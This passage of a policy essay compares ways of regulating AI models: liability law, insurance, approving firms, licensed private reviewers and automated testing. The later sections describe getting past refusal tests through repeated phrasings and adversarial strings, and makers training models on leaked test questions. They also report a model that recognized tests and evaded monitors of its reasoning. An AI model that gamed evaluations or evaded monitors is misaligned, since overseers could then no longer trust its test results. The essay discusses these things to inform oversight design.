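Rogers reports a 32% fall in prices, but the estimate is a change of −0.32 in the logarithm of the price, which is a fall of about 27%. The 600% increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it started from a low base. A device type that had attracted a new firm about once every 14 years now attracted one every two years.

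The safety results for the move to class II are less reassuring than the table suggests. Compared with one group, hospitalizations showed a statistically significant rise of about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25. Comparisons with the other two groups gave increases of about the same size, but those estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The study covered only 12 device types, so it could easily miss real harm.

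Rogers estimates that the move to class I left yearly hospitalizations 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, the Brookings economist Fiedler objected that the FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these moves took place. The reclassified types averaged 0.14 hospitalizations a year before the move, yet Rogers estimates a fall of 1.77. A count can't fall by more than its starting value, so most of the effect must come from reports rising in the comparison group.

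Rogers replies that serious reports from hospitals and other sources, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. In the long run, the reclassified types had about half as many recalls as the comparison group. Some improvement in safety is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other devices, particularly those still in class III, because the FDA chose device types that looked safer than the rest of their class. He considers the overall benefit unclear, partly because the study relies on a guess about how much of a patent's value is a gain to society.

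Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to liability. In the 1990s, courts often treated clearance as protection against injury suits, and class I devices had no such protection. Makers that escaped review therefore became easier to sue. Larger firms, which had more to lose in court, made most of the safety gains. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types to class I. Most of them already lacked legal protection, and Rogers found no change in safety.

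The timing is a problem for this explanation. *Lohr* weakened the protection for class II devices in the same year as the first large group of moves. Makers whose devices stayed in class II therefore also became easier to sue, and the difference between the two groups may have been small.

Rogers also points to maturity, since makers and regulators learn less from a review once they know how a product fails. Rogers estimates that lighter rules stop making serious events more common once a device type has been on the market for about 30 years if it moves to class II, or 63 years if it moves to class I. These ages are rough because they come from a line fitted through scattered results. But fine-tuned chatbots have been on sale for only a few years, and most of their makers are not large firms, so the study gives little support for relying on lawsuits alone to control those makers.

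### Who counts as the maker of a modified model?

Europe's main new law on liability is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI.

The directive applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products can also come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Member states have until 9 December to change their laws, but in June many were making little progress, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Until a country changes its laws, a victim there generally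 can't rely on the directive against a private company.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should borrow the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, so that the same test determines who has regulatory duties and who is liable for harm. A company that trained away a model's refusals would then usually be liable as its manufacturer. The new manufacturer is not liable for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. The original developer may remain liable if it consented to the change, which could matter for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service.

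The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property and data. It also covers psychological harm, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes. It doesn't cover discrimination or a business's financial losses, so the furniture shop couldn't use it to recover money its assistant had paid to fraudsters. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the software company or on national law. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other AI cases.

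The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model for free is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects. The exemption puts many publishers outside the directive, since many popular models come from individuals with no stated affiliation. It may not cover large companies that give models away to attract customers to their other services, because a court could see that as commercial activity.

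The directive is also meant to ensure that victims can always claim against a business in the EU, even if the manufacturer is abroad, according to the news site EUbusiness. This works for goods with an importer, but it is unlikely to help someone who downloads a free model directly from an anonymous foreign account.

American law is less settled. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue the systems' developers in federal court. A business that deployed someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

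Meanwhile, judges have to apply older product law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with claims against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable for supplying a component, the underlying model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision, and it doesn't bind other judges.

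### One injury, three companies

Suppose a small company fine-tunes a base model on cheerful coaching conversations and sells the resulting model to a gym chain, which offers it to members as a fitness coach. A member tells the coach that her chest hurts. The coach urges her to finish her workout, and she has a heart attack that costs her €300,000 in care and lost income.

Hacker and Holweg recommend comparing a derivative model with its unmodified base model, and this comparison could also show who should pay. An expert could give each model the member's conversation 1,000 times and count the dangerous answers. The table shows three possible results.

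| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | The company that fine-tuned it |
| 90 | 90 | The base model's developer |
| 30 | 90 | Both |

If both companies are responsible, the member can collect the full €300,000 from either of them, and they settle the shares between themselves. Suppose a court gives the developer a third of the blame because the base model produced a third as many dangerous answers. The developer's share is €100,000 and the fine-tuner's is €200,000. If the fine-tuner has only €50,000, the developer pays the remaining €250,000. If each company owed only its own share, the member would get €150,000.

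The gym could be liable too. If it sold the coach under its own brand, the directive might treat it as a manufacturer. Otherwise, its liability under national law would depend on whether it had been careless, for instance by ignoring complaints. A German court applied this approach to Google in 2013, ruling that the company had to act once it learned that its search box was suggesting defamatory phrases about someone. If the gym had told the coach never to let members quit, the expert could also test the fine-tuned model without that instruction.

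This test needs a clear threshold for how common a fault must be before the developer shares the blame, and Hacker and Holweg don't give one. Without it, even one dangerous answer in 100,000 might count, since an expert could detect that with enough repetitions. The companies must also have kept the exact versions involved, because repeating the same fine-tuning can produce a very different model.

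Getting this evidence could be the member's biggest difficulty. Under the directive, a court can order companies to disclose evidence. The court can also presume that the product was defective or caused the harm if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the member shows that it is likely. The companies can try to prove otherwise. Under ordinary negligence law in Europe and the United States, the member normally has to prove her case herself.

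Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of original models that experts could use in such disputes. If a developer hadn't deposited its model, the court would presume that the original was at fault unless the developer showed otherwise. This would need new legislation, but no official would have to examine a model before its release.

### Insurance for makers that can't pay

Insurance could pay the victims of a judgment-proof company, but such a company has little reason to buy it. If the fine-tuner with €50,000 has a 2% yearly chance of causing a €2 million injury, full insurance would cost at least €40,000 a year. Without insurance, the company would lose only €1,000 a year on average, because it can lose no more than its €50,000, so most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

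Rogers suggests requiring device makers whose assets fall below a threshold to carry liability insurance. According to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, whether that makes products safer depends on whether insurers can tell which companies take precautions. If the insurer halves the premium to €20,000 for companies that run the €5,000 safety test, the fine-tuner will run it. If the insurer can't tell who has run the test, running it doesn't lower the premium, so compulsory insurance removes even the weak incentive the fine-tuner had before.

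An insurer could probably check the test results of one fixed version of a model, but it would struggle with a product that changes every week. It also has little claims history for setting prices. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business cover. If cover were unavailable or badly overpriced, requiring it would keep useful products off the market, much as an expensive approval would.

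Requiring makers to have a minimum amount of assets is simpler but cruder. A €2 million minimum for fine-tuners would exclude this company no matter how useful or carefully tested its product was.

Lawmakers could instead make a richer company pay for a smaller one's mistakes, as employers commonly have to pay for their employees' mistakes. This suits a developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers, because it can charge risky customers more or turn them away. For an open model, the rule would meet the same objection as SB 1047, that the developer can't control what strangers do.

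### Harms too large for any company

Even the largest developers are judgment-proof against a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $200 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $20 million. It has no financial reason to consider the other $80 million.

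The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If the same flaw had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident first, adding $8 billion to the damages for that accident would restore the missing $80 million. A company worth $200 billion could pay that. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

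American nuclear plant operators must each carry $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which raises the total available to about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI developers would compensate more victims, but it would weaken each company's incentive to be careful unless riskier companies paid more.

Neither the extra damages nor the fund would deter someone who removes the refusals from an open model and publishes it anonymously. Criminal law can punish people who have no money, but the police would have to find the publisher, and copies of the model would already be in circulation.

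## Could regulators approve firms, license private reviewers or automate the tests?

Lawsuits and criminal charges come after the harm. A regulator that wants to check products beforehand, but can't examine millions of them itself, could approve the companies that make them, license private organizations to review them, or let software run the tests. The FDA has tried approving companies, California has passed a voluntary version of licensed private review, and app stores already rely on automated tests.

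### The FDA's attempt to approve software makers

The FDA launched its Pre-Cert pilot in July 2017 to test whether it could focus its reviews more on medical software companies and less on their products. It chose nine companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. FDA staff spent two days at each one looking for habits that lead to good software, according to RAPS's *Companies reflect on first steps in digital health*.

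The planned program had four steps, which FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines:

1. The FDA appraises the company, for example by checking how it tests its code and handles complaints.
2. The FDA decides whether a particular product from that company needs review before sale.
3. If it does, reviewers carry out a shorter review that skips what the appraisal has already covered.
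4. After launch, the company and the FDA monitor how the product performs in real use.

FDA staff tested the idea by writing mock applications that replaced some of the usual paperwork with appraisal results, then comparing them with ordinary applications. The ordinary review still decided whether each product could go on sale. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a company had passed or a full account of its appraisal. Short summaries, however, raised more questions than they answered, according to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

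The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mostly for legal reasons. It had limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal agency needs special permission to ask ten or more for the same information. It could formally use the new approach only for De Novo requests, which are rare, so it had few products to study. Each De Novo decision would also have set rules for later equivalent devices, including those from companies that nobody had appraised. The FDA could not require the nine companies to provide extra data.

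The design caused problems too. FDA staff had not fixed the appraisal criteria in advance, so the results were too vague to support decisions. The agency concluded that it would need a new law. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's compliance work on devices, agrees in *Digital Health Precertification* that Congress should give the idea more support.

A new law wouldn't remove the main difficulty. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the product for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A careful company can still build a program that misses tumors in patients unlike those in its training data. Companies also change. Google bought Fitbit during the pilot, and Pear went bankrupt the year after the pilot ended, so any approval of a firm would have to expire,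 or lapse when the firm changed hands.

### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 the imaging company Harrison.ai proposed a simpler scheme, with a past clearance replacing the appraisal. Its petition covered radiology programs that flag urgent scans, find suspicious areas or help with diagnosis. A maker that already had a clearance for a similar program could launch others without a new 510(k), provided it monitored them after sale, trained users and was open about how they worked. The FDA set out these terms in *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). If the agency hadn't answered within 180 days, the petition would have been granted automatically by law.

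The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. Its main reason, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that one clearance is weak evidence about a maker's next product. The agency had looked at all the products it cleared over several years under one product code, its label for a narrow type of device. It had put each submission on hold before clearing it, partly because of deficient test methods or results. Many of the makers already had an authorized product of the same general kind.

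Harrison.ai draws the opposite lesson from the holds. The company argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if every maker gets them, including experienced ones, the FDA should reconsider the evidence it demands. The numbers fit both readings. A hold pauses a review while the maker answers questions, and by Carey's account the FDA eventually cleared all these products. Reviewers may have found real gaps that the makers then filled, or they may routinely ask for more than they need. But the petition depended on experienced makers getting the testing right without a reviewer, and the holds are no evidence that they do.

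The FDA also doubted that radiologists would catch a program's mistakes. When a program flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether it is a false alarm. The petition gave the agency no way to evaluate a maker's monitoring plan. Most commenters opposed the exemption.

The refusal may keep useful products off the market without the loss being recorded. Harrison.ai says makers quietly drop features to get through review, and that the FDA counts refusals and withdrawals but not products whose features were cut. The company's nine American clearances cover 13 uses, while it says radiologists in Sydney or London can use tools that look for hundreds of findings. Harrison.ai has an obvious interest in making this argument.

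The FDA would have saved little staff time. It cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025. At 104 hours each, reviewing all of them takes about 26,500 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people.

### Regulating the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to companies rather than to models or uses. Their example threshold would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. They leave open what those companies would have to do. Approval is only one option in a range that runs from publishing safety information to something like the licensing and constant inspection of nuclear plants.

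They argue first that rules based on a model's size miss dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many larger ones. It almost certainly took too little computing to have fallen under California's SB 1047, had that bill become law. A company's budget changes more slowly than its methods and is easier for legislators to follow.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A developer may fine-tune a model, combine it with another and connect it to new tools in the same month. A regulator could have the developer report regularly on any major new abilities it has found, and report before any decision likely to add a serious risk. The regulator would then not have to decide which of these changes needs a new review.

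Some dangers aren't specific to any one model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug company's later actions don't usually make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous.

A developer might try to avoid regulation by splitting itself into subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Regulators could address this by treating companies under common control as one, as bank regulators already do. Dangerous abilities that spread to cheaper models from smaller companies are harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate such models.

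Their proposal therefore doesn't cover small modifiers. Alpaca cost under $600 to make, so someone would have to make about 1.7 million models like it in a year to cross the threshold. Williams and colleagues want large developers to supervise their customers, which would cover some modifiers but not anyone who downloads an open model.

Lowering the threshold would again leave regulators with too many approvals to handle. In China, 55,000 generative AI companies started up in the first half of 2026. Appraising new companies at that rate, with 104 hours spent on each, would take about 6,700 full-time staff. Approving firms saves work only when each firm makes many products, so it would not help with the 200 shops that have refund assistants, because each shop is a separate firm.

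### Licensed private regulators

If governments can't hire enough reviewers, they could let private companies do the work. In the fullest version of this idea, Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose an industry of private regulators. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.) It would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
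2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them and can fine those that don't.
5. The government measures the results among each regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licenses of regulators that fall short.

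Hadfield and Clark want to attract investment in tools for overseeing AI, which they think governments are poor at inventing. AI companies already build such tools, but each company decides for itself how safe its products must be. Under this scheme, elected governments would set the required level of safety, and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve it cheaply. A regulator could hold licenses from several countries, so a company wouldn't need a separate review in each.

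The scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator does a bad job. Suppose that each year 1 in 10,000 products causes a serious accident under a strict regulator, and 2 in 10,000 under a lenient one. If each regulator oversees 100,000 products, the government will see about 10 accidents a year under the strict regulator and 20 under the lenient one, and will soon suspect the lenient one. If each oversees only 5,000, the government will need 20 years to see as many accidents.

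When the possible harm is catastrophic, governments can't wait for results before judging a private regulator. In Hadfield and Clark's example of models that might help someone make a biological weapon, the government would appoint experts to judge whether a private regulator's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe from the best known attacks. This is sensible, but officials would again have to judge test methods, which they were thought to do badly.

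### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

When makers choose their reviewers, lenient reviewers attract the products that most need strict review, because makers of weak products gain the most from leniency. Suppose approval is worth $50,000 to a maker and every reviewer charges $20,000. A weak product has a 40% chance of passing with a strict reviewer and an 80% chance with a lenient one. Its maker can expect to gain nothing with the strict reviewer (0.4 × $50,000 − $20,000 = $0) and $20,000 with the lenient one (0.8 × $50,000 − $20,000 = $20,000). The maker of a good product that passes 95% of the time with either reviewer gains nothing by choosing the lenient one.

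The first version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Companies would have been immune from most injury lawsuits over a certified model unless they had caused the harm intentionally. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the committee's staff, warned of a "race to the bottom" as certifiers lowered their standards to win clients. Under the bill, a company that noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving cars could have kept them on the road, and the family of a pedestrian they killed could not have sued. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

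The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much milder. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

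SB 813 also lets verifiers charge the companies they assess a normal market rate, but bars payment that depends on the result. A company can still hire a different verifier the next year after a bad report. That pressure may be why the accredited reviewers of medical devices never won the FDA's trust. Radio certifiers are also paid by the companies they assess, but they have done better because a second laboratory can repeat their measurements.

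Taking the choice of reviewer away from the maker would help more. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Smokestacks are easier to measure than AI models, but the same three changes could apply to AI reviewers. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

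Another way to prevent shopping is to have only one reviewer. The American government is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, which all the leading developers would have to join. According to Lawfare, its rules would bind members as law does, but members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Developers could not switch to another reviewer, though they might gain control of the organization.

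Several proposals would make outside checks compulsory, but only for large developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two from 2026. SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in the spring, requires yearly audits of large-model developers with revenue above $500 million. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require licensed verifiers to check large developers twice a year. Neither bill makes release conditional on an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June and called for compulsory outside testing, with power to block a release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would do much the same.

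There may not be enough auditors for any of these options. In a letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said auditors lacked agreed procedures or professional standards. The groups were opposing a bill, but Europe's experience with medical certifiers suggests taking their warning seriously.

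### What an automated test costs

Software already does much of the screening in app stores, but regulators have been slower to use it. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that helps with tasks such as summarizing injury reports and comparing labels, though a person still makes the decision. Within weeks, some employees told reporters that it had cited studies that don't exist.

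China's rules show what an automated test might look like. Hadfield and Clark describe the 2024 technical requirements, which came before the current national standard. A developer needed at least 2,000 questions to check the content of answers, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

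Asking a model all 3,000 questions would cost $60 if each answer costs 1 cent and a second model marks it for another cent. Testing all 2,500 models added to Hugging Face each day would cost $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year. That is 8% of what the FDA spent on its device review program in 2025. Agents cost more to test because each test is a task with many steps, but even $1,000 per agent would be a small fraction of the price of a human review.

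The larger expense comes from errors. Suppose 1% of the 2,500 daily models are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. It will flag about 23 dangerous models and 124 safe ones each day. If a person then spends 40 hours reviewing each flagged model, the regulator needs about 1,250 full-time reviewers. Without the test it would need more than 21,000, so the test saves a lot of work but still leaves more than most regulators could handle.

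Real error rates depend on what the software has to judge. Zhang and colleagues could measure how often Stemma misjudged a model's ancestry, because a model either descends from another or it doesn't. But whether an answer about medicines or explosives is harmful depends on who is asking and why, and two careful people may mark it differently. A regulator would have to compare the software's marks with those of several experts before it could know the software's error rate.

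### Why a pass can mislead

Even a correctly marked test covers only the questions in it. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests passes the Chinese test, but someone who tries 14 phrasings of a request has about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%), if each attempt is independent. Attackers can also use software to search for strings of apparently meaningless characters that switch off a model's refusals, a weakness that a fixed list of ordinary questions won't reveal.

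Makers can also train for the test. If the questions leak, a developer can teach a model to refuse those 500 and little else. Using new questions each time prevents this, but a model can still pass by luck. A model that refuses 93% of harmful requests should fail, but on 500 random questions it has about a 4% chance of scoring 95% or better. If its maker gets 50 attempts, the chance of passing at least once is nearly 90%. Makers of cheap derivatives can easily produce 50 versions, so a regulator would need to limit attempts or charge for them.

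Some models now show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model in November 2026, describes more such signs than before, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good score is harder to trust when a model recognizes the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves better during it.

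Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model could learn in training to behave differently during tests, without anyone programming it to. The remedy in both cases is to check behavior in ordinary use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do that by sampling real conversations, if privacy rules allow, but nobody can do it for a copy that a stranger runs on a laptop.

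### How the options compare

The table judges each option by the four kinds of failure, for a market with many cheap AI products.

| | Approving firms | Licensed private reviewers | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | Short for approved firms, but new firms must wait for an appraisal | Long until there are enough reviewers | Hours, except for products that need a human check |
| Hazards waved through | Faults specific to one product, even from careful firms | Many, if makers choose their reviewers and accidents are rare | New kinds of attack, and behavior that appears only outside tests |
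| Products on sale without permission | Little help, since anonymous makers won't apply | Little help, for the same reason | Some help, if websites test every model they host |
| Useful products never offered | Products from new firms with no record | Products whose makers can't afford the fee | Safe products that fail by mistake |

Approving firms suits a market in which a few large developers each make many products. Private reviewers suit products whose makers can pay for a review and whose faults a second reviewer could confirm. Automated tests are the only option that a volunteer with a free model could afford, and the only one that could run without the maker applying. Hugging Face could test each model when it is uploaded and hold back those that fail until a person has looked at them. A maker could still publish a rejected model elsewhere, but would lose the audience of Hugging Face,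 the largest such site.
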